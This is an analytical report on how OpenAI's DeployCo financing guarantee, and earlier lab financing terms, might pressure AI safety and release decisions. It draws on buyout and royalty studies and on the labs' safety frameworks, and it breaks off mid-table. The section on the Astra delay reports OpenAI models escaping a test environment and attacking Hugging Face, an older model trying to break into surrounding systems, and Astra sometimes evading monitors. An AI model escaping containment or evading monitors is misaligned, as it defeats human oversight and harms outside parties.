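Elsewhere, buyouts made companies safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought listed US companies. The fall was 11% to 15%, according to *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, an article from Terry College of Business at Wardlaw's university. The companies also committed fewer safety violations. The new owners cut more jobs at the safer workplaces, so closing the most dangerous ones doesn't explain the improvement.

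The main weakness is that private equity firms may choose to buy companies whose safety was about to improve anyway. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. In a draft paper, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no fall in injuries at companies that were private before the buyout. They linked the fall at listed companies to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results. If that is right, OpenAI's plan to list its shares could put more pressure on safety than its deal with private equity firms does.

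*The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) found that a chain's restaurants also became cleaner, safer and better maintained after a buyout. It used health inspection records, which exist for every US restaurant, and covered 2002 to 2012 (Bernstein and Sheen, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016).

Many chains own some of their restaurants and let independent franchisees run others under the same name. A new owner of the chain has little control over the franchised restaurants, so Bernstein and Sheen used them as a comparison. The chain-owned restaurants improved more, which suggests that the new owners caused the improvement. But inspections measure how a kitchen operates, not how many customers fall ill.

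A Dutch study, *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, followed 56,000 employees of companies that went through buyouts and found no evidence of harm to their health. But they did lose income and jobs, and those in poorer health lost far more.

### Who notices bad quality, and who pays for it

The buyouts may have turned out differently because of who could see a drop in quality and who paid for it.

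| Study | After the buyout | Who can judge quality | Who pays for a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | 11% higher mortality | Patients are ill and often can't compare homes | Mostly patients; the home may lose little revenue |
| Cohn and colleagues | 11% to 15% fewer injuries | Workers can see many of the hazards | Workers, but also the employer, through wages and lost production |
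| Bernstein and Sheen | Cleaner, safer restaurants | Customers and health inspectors | Customers, but also the restaurant, which loses trade |

None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and three cases could fit many other explanations. Nursing homes also have very thin profit margins, between 1% and 2% a year, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, so an owner who wants a high return has little to cut except care. But Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, told Quartz that the owners' incentives were misaligned with the patients' interests and that homes had little financial reason to provide better care, which is much the same as the explanation in the table.

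AI models have some features of both restaurants and nursing homes. A business can tell within weeks whether a model writes good software, and can switch to a competitor if it doesn't. The business can't easily tell whether the lab tested the model for rare but dangerous behaviour, and the people harmed by that behaviour may not be customers. Owners and investors who want satisfied customers would therefore press a lab to improve what customers notice, but they might not press it to test for anything else.

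The research on buyouts applies more directly to installing models than to releasing them, because the private equity firms control many of DeployCo's intended customers but not DeployCo itself. If one of these firms owns a chain of clinics and DeployCo fits a model into the clinics' patient records, the firm has a large say in how much checking to pay for, and patients may never learn that a model was involved. The nursing home results are a reason to worry about that arrangement whether or not anyone has guaranteed the investor's return.

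### Drug royalties

None of the companies in these studies is known to have promised investors both a floor and a cap on returns, as in the DeployCo deal. Drug developers sign contracts that come closer, called synthetic royalties, in which an investor pays now for a percentage of a drug's future sales. Many of these contracts cap the investor's total return at a multiple of the amount invested.

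In deals from 2020 to 2025, the median cap was 1.9 times the investment, with a range of 1.43 to 4 times, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's survey *Royalty Finance in Life Sciences 2026* (2026). Many other deals had no cap. The cap depends heavily on how likely the drug is to reach the market. In Covington's *Synthetic Royalty and Drug Development Financing Study 2019-2023* (2024), the median cap was 1.94 times for drugs that had regulatory approval or had finished their trials, and 4.25 times for drugs still in trials.

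If the DeployCo guarantee compounds, its investors will receive at least 2.24 times their money after five years, which is more than the median royalty investor's maximum. The comparison is rough because royalty investors collect money as sales come in and can reinvest it.

When a cap is set as a multiple of the investment, the timing of payment matters much less to the company than to the investor. An investor who received 1.9 times its money in one payment would earn 13.7% a year if the payment came after five years and 8.4% if it came after eight, but the company would owe the same amount either way. Under DeployCo's guarantee, OpenAI would owe more the longer it waited if the return keeps compounding until it pays.

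Some royalty contracts deal with this by raising the cap if sales arrive late. Suppose an investor pays $100 million, and the cap is $190 million if the company pays it in full within six years and $230 million otherwise. A company that expects to finish one month before the deadline would owe $40 million more if a three-month delay in launching the drug pushed back the final payment by three months. If it expected to finish a year early, the same delay would add nothing. A $190 million debt growing at 17.5% a year would increase by about $7.8 million over three months, whenever the delay came. A step-up in the cap can therefore put far more pressure on one decision than a high rate of return does.

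Royalty contracts also differ in what happens if the drug fails. Covington's *Synthetic Royalty and Drug Development Financing Study 2019-2025* (2026) treats a requirement to repay the financing as a separate term. Without that requirement, the investor's return is capped but has no guaranteed minimum, and the investor loses its money if there are no sales. In the release example above, a cap without a guaranteed minimum gave the lab a reason to release early, while a cap with one did not.

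These surveys describe the contracts rather than what companies did after signing them, so they don't show whether a step-up changes how a company develops a drug. A good test would compare how quickly similar drugs with and without a step-up went through trials, and how often regulators rejected them or asked for more data. Even then, companies desperate for cash may accept harsher terms, and might have hurried without them.

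A drug company also cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. It can rush a trial or design a less demanding one, but it can't skip it. Apogee Therapeutics' May 2026 contract includes an exhibit that sets out criteria for success in a clinical trial. If step-ups turned out to be harmless in this industry, the regulator might be the reason, and a lab that decides for itself when a model is ready would not have the same protection.

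### How far the results carry over

Taken at face value, the evidence on debt suggests that DeployCo's guarantee is too small to matter much. The compounded floor is probably less than 7% of OpenAI's total assets. If it were ordinary debt, and OpenAI responded as the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study did, injuries would rise by less than 2%. Injuries are a poor stand-in for decisions about AI models, so this figure gives only a rough sense of the effect's size. But the effect of debt would have to be many times stronger at an AI lab for the guarantee to make a noticeable difference.

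OpenAI's solvency also suggests that the guarantee is less likely to harm safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. The deal also brings in cash now, while the guarantee may not require any until 2031. In the studies of workplaces and mines, extra cash reduced injuries. The safety benefit here may be slight, because DeployCo's money pays for engineers and acquisitions, not for testing new models. Still, in its early years the deal seems more likely to relieve a shortage of cash than to cause one.

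OpenAI's ordinary losses are a more serious concern. The apparent $20 billion rise in its cash burn forecast for 2026 equals up to 15% of its assets. In Cohn and Wardlaw's tests, a change in cash flow of that size would mean roughly 8% to 12% more injuries. This estimate overstates the pressure on OpenAI to the extent that the rise comes from spending the company chose, for example on larger training runs, rather than from a sudden loss of income.

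Evidence from these industries may also understate the risk at a lab. Most of the failures in the studies hurt people the company depends on, such as passengers, workers or customers, while an AI model could harm people who have no dealings with the lab. Regulators also inspect airlines, mines, restaurants and nursing homes, and the harm from financial pressure might have been greater without those inspections.

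Large accidents are too rare for this kind of research. Rose had about 980 accidents, and her main estimate was still only borderline statistically significant. Her estimates for fatal accidents alone were less precise. A researcher would need about 3,000 accidents in each of two equal groups of companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% difference between them. There are only a few frontier labs, and each releases a handful of major models a year. Even if guarantees made serious failures 7% more likely, nobody could detect the increase from the labs' records.

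Case studies can partly fill the gap. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw recount that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. But investigators study sites where something went wrong, and other refineries may have put off similar repairs without an accident. One case can therefore show how cost-cutting leads to disaster, but not how often it does.

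DeployCo's installation work probably resembles these settings more than a model release does. A factory manager with a tight budget can put off maintenance or shorten training without asking anyone senior. A DeployCo team could likewise skip checks on a customer's system to finish on time. With around a hundred projects running at once, small failures would be common enough to count. The release of a major model, by contrast, is a single decision that senior managers make and outsiders watch closely.

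A team might run fewer tests before a release, or spend less time following up a worrying result, and still release the model on the planned day. An assessor who checks only whether the lab brought its release dates forward could miss this gradual neglect. The studies of airlines and workplaces are better evidence for this kind of neglect than for earlier launches.

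## What earlier financing terms did to decisions at AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted unusual conditions from investors and suppliers before. These deals resemble DeployCo more closely than the nursing home and refinery cases do, but there are only a handful of them. A lab may also have its own reasons for doing what its investors reward, so an action that followed a condition wasn't necessarily caused by it.

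### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor and employee agreed in advance to a limit on their returns, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

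An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The stake would have to grow by 58% a year to reach that in ten years. The table compares this cap with a much lower one.

| What the stake would be worth with no cap | Investor receives, cap of 100 times | Investor receives, cap of 5 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $200 million | $200 million | $50 million |
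| $1 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |

Suppose one business plan would certainly double a $10 million stake to $20 million, while a riskier one has a 10% chance of making it worth $500 million and otherwise leaves nothing. An ordinary shareholder prefers the risky plan, which is worth $50 million on average. So does an investor whose return is capped at 100 times the stake, because $500 million is below the $1 billion cap. With a cap of five times, the investor can receive at most $50 million, so the risky plan is worth only $5 million on average and the investor prefers the safe one. A cap of 100 times changes such choices only when a plan could make the stake worth more than $1 billion.

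Other terms OpenAI set in 2019 probably protected release decisions better than the cap did, because they applied at every level of profit. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also wrote that it would merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. DeployCo's investors, by contrast, are reportedly guaranteed a return.

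A month before it announced the cap, OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released that version in November 2019, began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022, all while the cap was in force. So the cap did not stop OpenAI from becoming a commercial company. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have moved faster without the cap, because its models, its funding from Microsoft and its competition all changed at the same time.

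OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they had reached single digits. A cap that low can affect what investors want. In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap of 100 times would rise by 20% a year from 2025, to about 250 times by 2030. An investor who has reached a fixed cap wants the money at once, because waiting adds nothing, but a cap that grows by 20% a year can make waiting worthwhile.

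OpenAI described the cap on investors' returns as a way to share the proceeds if AI made the company extraordinarily rich. Some critics of its removal thought it also restrained investors' desire for profit. A cap of 100 times their investment suits the first purpose much better, because it has almost no effect on a company of ordinary value.

In May 2025 Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong companies. Critics replied that if competition was going to keep profits below the caps, investors had no reason to want them removed. That argument is weaker for investors with low caps. Ignoring dilution, someone who invested at a $157 billion valuation with returns capped at five times their investment would reach the cap at a valuation of $785 billion, so they could object to it without expecting OpenAI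 to earn trillions.

The caps ended on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Such a company has to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares.

Removing OpenAI's profit caps changed the incentives of the nonprofit that controls it, as well as those of investors. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have made a large profit only if OpenAI became valuable enough to exceed them. It now gains about $26 for every $100 increase in the company's value, so it benefits financially from ordinary commercial success. That could make it less willing to delay a profitable release, though its directors do not personally receive the money.

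### Money that depended on a restructuring

OpenAI's investors had pushed for it to restructure. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and could reportedly reclaim the money or renegotiate if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

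Under OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control. After opposition from former employees, civil society groups and Elon Musk, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The attorneys general oversee charities in their states and could have tried to block the restructuring. They let it go ahead in October after OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep its power to appoint the company's directors and certain safety powers. OpenAI finished about nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline and nearly a year before the earlier investors' deadline.

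This sequence fits the idea that the money influenced the timing. Losing $20 billion of SoftBank's round would have removed about half of the roughly $40 billion in cash that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

But OpenAI had its own reasons to restructure. Ordinary shares would make it easier to raise money later and to list on a stock exchange. Before the October 2024 investors signed, the press was already reporting that OpenAI was considering the change, so the investors' condition may only have held the company to an existing plan.

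The threats had also become less credible by the time OpenAI finished restructuring. In October 2025 its employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, which made the 2024 investors' stakes worth nearly three times what they had paid. Few of those investors would have asked for their original money back, and SoftBank would have given up a good price by refusing to buy more shares at the March valuation. But buyers at $500 billion probably expected the restructuring to go through, and the price might have fallen if it had failed.

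A right to reclaim an investment is a put option, like the floor in DeployCo, and it matters most when the company is doing badly. If OpenAI's value had collapsed in 2025, it would have faced repayment demands just as it was struggling to raise money. Because its value rose instead, we can learn little from this episode about how OpenAI would behave if investors wanted to enforce such a right.

The deadline may have helped the attorneys general too. OpenAI needed them not to object, and a long court fight could have cost it SoftBank's money, so it had reason to make concessions. In general, a payment deadline gives bargaining power to anyone whose consent the lab needs. If a regulator had to approve each new model, a lab that needed money quickly might offer more safety testing to get a faster decision. Without such a regulator, the same time pressure could lead the lab to do less testing.

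Neither condition is known to have required OpenAI to release anything. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025, during the negotiations, but the launch did not help complete the restructuring. A strong model might have helped OpenAI replace SoftBank's money if the talks failed, as it might have in any funding round.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new funding in February, including $50 billion from Amazon. Amazon said it would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met." Press reports suggested that one of these conditions might be achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

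The contract, attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), confirms part of this. Amazon would have to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI listed on a US stock exchange or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon blacked out the event's definition, so the public cannot tell whether the milestone was technical or commercial. After the event, Amazon would have five business days to pay. It could also buy any of the shares earlier. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or sooner if the two companies ended their agreement to develop products together.

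According to GeekWire, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That makes an AGI condition less likely, but it doesn't rule out a payment that starts when OpenAI reaches AGI. Amazon expected to pay within months, which is probably better evidence that the milestone was something more ordinary.

Even if the milestone was the release of a model, reaching it would have been worth less than $35 billion to OpenAI, because Amazon would get shares in return. The price of those shares was fixed in February at about $688 each. Selling to Amazon would have gained OpenAI $3.5 billion if other investors would have paid 10% less for the same shares, and lost it the same amount if they would have paid 10% more. So the higher OpenAI's share price rose, the less reason it had to hurry towards the milestone, unless it badly needed the cash.

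The contract also postpones Amazon's duty to pay during a "Specified Event," whose definition is secret. OpenAI must tell Amazon within two business days of senior managers learning of one. The event could in principle be a serious safety failure, in which case the clause would encourage caution, but it could also be a lawsuit or a commercial dispute.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion of its investment in OpenAI by July 31. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the conditional money in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain why it paid.

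The split payment suggests that Amazon chose to buy early, since the milestone would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares at once. But the contract also let Amazon buy in stages if it could legally buy only some of the shares, so reaching the milestone and then waiting for regulatory approval could also have split the payment. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, between the February agreement and the final payment. Without the milestone's definition, it is impossible to know whether the launch was related to the money.

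### Revenue targets at Anthropic

Anthropic has a deal that rewards sales more directly. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to the company, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Contracts that Anthropic filed before its share offering show that Google can tie its money to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the filed contracts.

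A company can meet a revenue target by releasing a model early, but also by installing existing models, raising prices or signing up more customers. If the targets were well below Anthropic's actual revenue, they may never have influenced a decision. If they were close to it, delaying a model could have lost Anthropic access to billions of dollars, at least until its November share offering brought in far more than Google had promised.

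### Commitments to buy computing power

Both labs have much larger obligations that they do not call debt. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 but about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing power. That is about 74 times DeployCo's compounded floor of $8.96 billion.

OpenAI plans to spend even more. In July it projected spending about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The whole floor would pay for about 19 days of that spending at the average rate. Yet OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash over those years, less than the $305 billion it had projected in May, partly because its partners are financing much of the construction. Those partners will presumably want to recover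 their money through what they later charge OpenAI.

OpenAI's cancellation rights are mostly unknown. GeekWire reports that OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud service and expanded its Amazon cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, but the Amazon contract is not public. Even if OpenAI could cancel half of the $665 billion, the rest would be about 37 times the floor.

Anthropic's public filings are much more informative. The minimum commitments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX terms come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

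| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Period | How Anthropic could pay less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If it uses less, it still pays the difference |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
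| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Initial periods end in January and March 2027 | Either side can then leave with 90 days' notice |

Delaying a model for more testing does not appear to be grounds for cancelling the Amazon or Microsoft contracts. If a delay reduced customers' use of Anthropic's models, the company would still owe the minimum amounts. Anthropic gets more time to pay if a supplier delivers late, but not if Anthropic itself is late.

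About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional or can be terminated, for example because a supplier still has to find financing. Most of that amount is due in later years. Only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 falls in this category.

The bill for those twelve months averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Delaying one model by three months would not eliminate that revenue, since customers could keep using the older models. Anthropic also had about $264 billion available after its share sales, enough to cover nearly four years at that rate with no revenue, though its other costs would use up the money sooner. It could therefore afford to delay a model for now.

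*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, which makes Anthropic's compute commitments riskier. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." This is unusually direct evidence that a lab sees its fixed bills as a reason to sell more. But companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic did not say that it would release models sooner.

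The documented change at Anthropic is to its sales contracts. Kahn reports that the company has tried to move business customers onto multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with lower prices in exchange for minimum spending. Such contracts make revenue more predictable without a new model, and might make delaying one easier to afford. They are common among software companies, so Anthropic might have wanted them anyway.

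Minimum payments can also make safety testing cheaper. If Anthropic has already paid for chips that customers are not using, running more tests on them costs little. When demand exceeds capacity, more tests take chips away from paying customers or force the company to buy more. Demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when the company used $5 billion of computing power bought on short contracts at unusually high prices.

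One of Anthropic's obligations grows over time, as DeployCo's floor probably does. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent. Rijo reports that notes issued under normal conditions carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used the full amount, a quarter's interest would be about $0.95 billion, compared with about $0.37 billion on DeployCo's floor after five years. But the interest accumulates whether or not Anthropic releases a model, so delaying a release would increase the interest owed only if it postponed repayment.

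### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

Microsoft receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, including revenue earned through other cloud companies. If OpenAI earned $10 billion a quarter, its payments to Microsoft would equal the whole compounded floor in about 13 months. Unlike the floor, the payment shrinks when sales fall, so it cannot by itself leave OpenAI with a large bill after a bad quarter.

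In the release example, an early release earned 80 on average and a delayed one 83.3. After giving Microsoft 20%, the lab keeps 64 or 66.6, so it still prefers to wait. If the extra testing costs 3 and the lab pays all of it, waiting is still worth 0.3 more than releasing early when there is no revenue share. With the 20% share, waiting is worth about 0.4 less, so the lab releases early. A revenue share can therefore reverse a close decision, because Microsoft takes part of the benefit of testing but pays none of the cost.

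Under the October 2025 agreement, the payments were to continue until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to seek that confirmation. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would instead pay the same percentage through 2030, whatever its technology achieved, up to a total limit. If OpenAI doesn't reach the limit first, it will keep more of each sale made in 2031 than in 2030, which gives it a small reason to delay sales near the end of the agreement.

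### Corporate structure and model releases

The best evidence that investors changed what a lab did concerns OpenAI's corporate structure. Investors in 2024 and 2025 asked OpenAI to restructure by a set date, with billions of dollars at stake, and OpenAI did so in time, giving them ordinary shares without profit caps. They did not get everything in OpenAI's original plan, because the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI might also have restructured without their demands.

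No comparable evidence links a financing term to the release of a model. Amazon's secret milestone is the only known condition in these deals that might have required a release. Comparing release dates with payment dates does not help much, because OpenAI releases major models so often that one will fall shortly before almost any large payment. It would be more informative to compare the release schedule and tests a lab planned before signing a deal with what it did afterwards, but no lab appears to have published such records.

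SoftBank could cut its investment unless OpenAI took one specific step, but OpenAI can pay DeployCo's investors their guaranteed return from any cash it has, whether from a new model, an old one or other investors.

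## Where payment deadlines meet safety commitments

DeployCo's guarantee does not require OpenAI to release anything new. But a lab that needs cash might still be tempted to release a model before it finishes testing. Whether it releases the model early depends partly on its safety commitments and on who can change or override them.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main document here, covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or greatly speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may deploy such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

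A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. It has to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group considers how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work and what other companies have already released, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

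OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The chief executive or their delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide on a release without it. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process, so OpenAI can rewrite it without anyone else's consent.

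The chief executive, who decides on releases, also answers to investors for revenue. The advisory group's list of considerations does not include cost, but no rule stops the chief executive from considering it. The group must also keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praised the 2025 version for covering the dangers of models that OpenAI uses internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If the framework required, say, 95% confidence, a chief executive under financial pressure would have to break the rule openly to deploy with less. Because the framework only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, the executive could instead conclude in good faith that they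 are good enough.

### How OpenAI has changed its rules

Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. It now releases High-capability models if it has adequate safeguards. The old rating measured the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI wrote that it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not been using them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new requirements as stronger.

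The 2025 version also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and still protect people better than the competitor does. Fortune wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival already had, which is roughly right but leaves out the conditions.

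A lab under financial pressure would find this clause useful because its competitors' releases also threaten its revenue. But the lab would have to announce publicly that it was using the clause, which would make it a poor way to relax safeguards quietly.

OpenAI also changed how it tests models. It wrote that it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed tests suited to that pace. It would rely on automated tests for every covered model, with slower expert studies from time to time. This is a documented case of faster releases changing how a lab tests. OpenAI gave a technical reason for the faster pace, which was that it could now improve models without as much new training. Automated tests can be more consistent than human ones, but they measure only proxies for a dangerous ability, and an expert might find something they miss.

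OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to a security breach the month before and to the abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, but nothing in its account suggests that the listing prompted the revision.

### The delay to Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI's Astra model was not involved, but on August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would test the model further and slow its development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing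 cyber capabilities*, 2026).

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The company put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

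The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first Critical model and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's commitments can withstand financial pressure. The company had promised DeployCo's investors their return in May, filed for a share listing in June and was losing more than $10 billion a quarter, yet it held back its most important new model. At its expected rate for 2026, it burned about $3.3 billion of cash in those 27 days. Assuming the guaranteed return compounds, DeployCo's floor grew by about $50 million over the same period, and it would have grown by the same amount if Astra had come out on time.

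The delay was short, however, and OpenAI had not published a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much later Astra came out than planned. The company had also just suffered an embarrassing breach, and it might be less cautious about a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework, and nobody else can settle the question because OpenAI interprets its own rule. It paused some training on Astra but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still planning that update on August 18, and neither of its September announcements mentions a new version. OpenAI could reply that it set the stricter security standards in August and that the framework does not require them to be part of its text.

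The release was not obviously premature. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it was still running a new round of attacks on them. The continued testing could have been an extra check or a sign of haste.

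### Commitments that are harder to change

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The February 2026 version removed that promise and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers paused on their own, the least careful ones would set the pace. It did not mention its investors, though pressure from competitors and pressure from investors are hard to separate when a lab that falls behind loses revenue.

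California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but they must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI expected to burn every 12 minutes in 2026. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, although a public finding that a lab broke its own rules could drive customers away. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

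OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But when OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it wrote that practices going beyond the law would stay in the Preparedness Framework, where a regulator probably has less power to enforce them.

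The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and the AI Act behind it is binding. A signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them to the EU's AI Office, and may not put a model that fails them on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $390 million based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which might cost a lab more than the fine.

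OpenAI has less freedom to change the safety commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 than any of its others. Under these commitments, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own thresholds. The company's directors must also consider the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety questions.

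The table runs from the commitments that would probably bend most easily under financial pressure to those that would bend least.

| Commitment | Who decides on a release | Can cost or competition count? | Can the lab change it alone? | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Competition can, on conditions; no rule on cost | Yes | OpenAI |
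| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's leadership | Competition can | Yes, with its board's approval | Mostly Anthropic |
| SB 53 | The developer | Depends on the developer's framework | It can change its framework but must publish the reasons | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Depends on the developer's framework | Much as in California | New York's attorney general |
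| EU code of practice | The developer, by criteria it explains to the AI Office | Only within those criteria | It can change its criteria but not the AI Act | European Commission |
| Undertakings to the attorneys general | OpenAI, but the nonprofit's safety committee can halt it | Not in directors' safety decisions | No | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |

A commitment near the top can still have stricter terms. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sometimes requires the company to stop work on a dangerous model, while SB 53 does not require this of developers. The committee that can halt OpenAI's releases consists of the company's own directors, so this power is effective only if they are willing to use it.

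### How sales pressure could reach a release

DeployCo earns money by installing models, so financial pressure on it could affect OpenAI's release decisions only indirectly. This could happen in at least four ways, but the evidence for each does not show that financial pressure has affected a release.

| Route | What is documented | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
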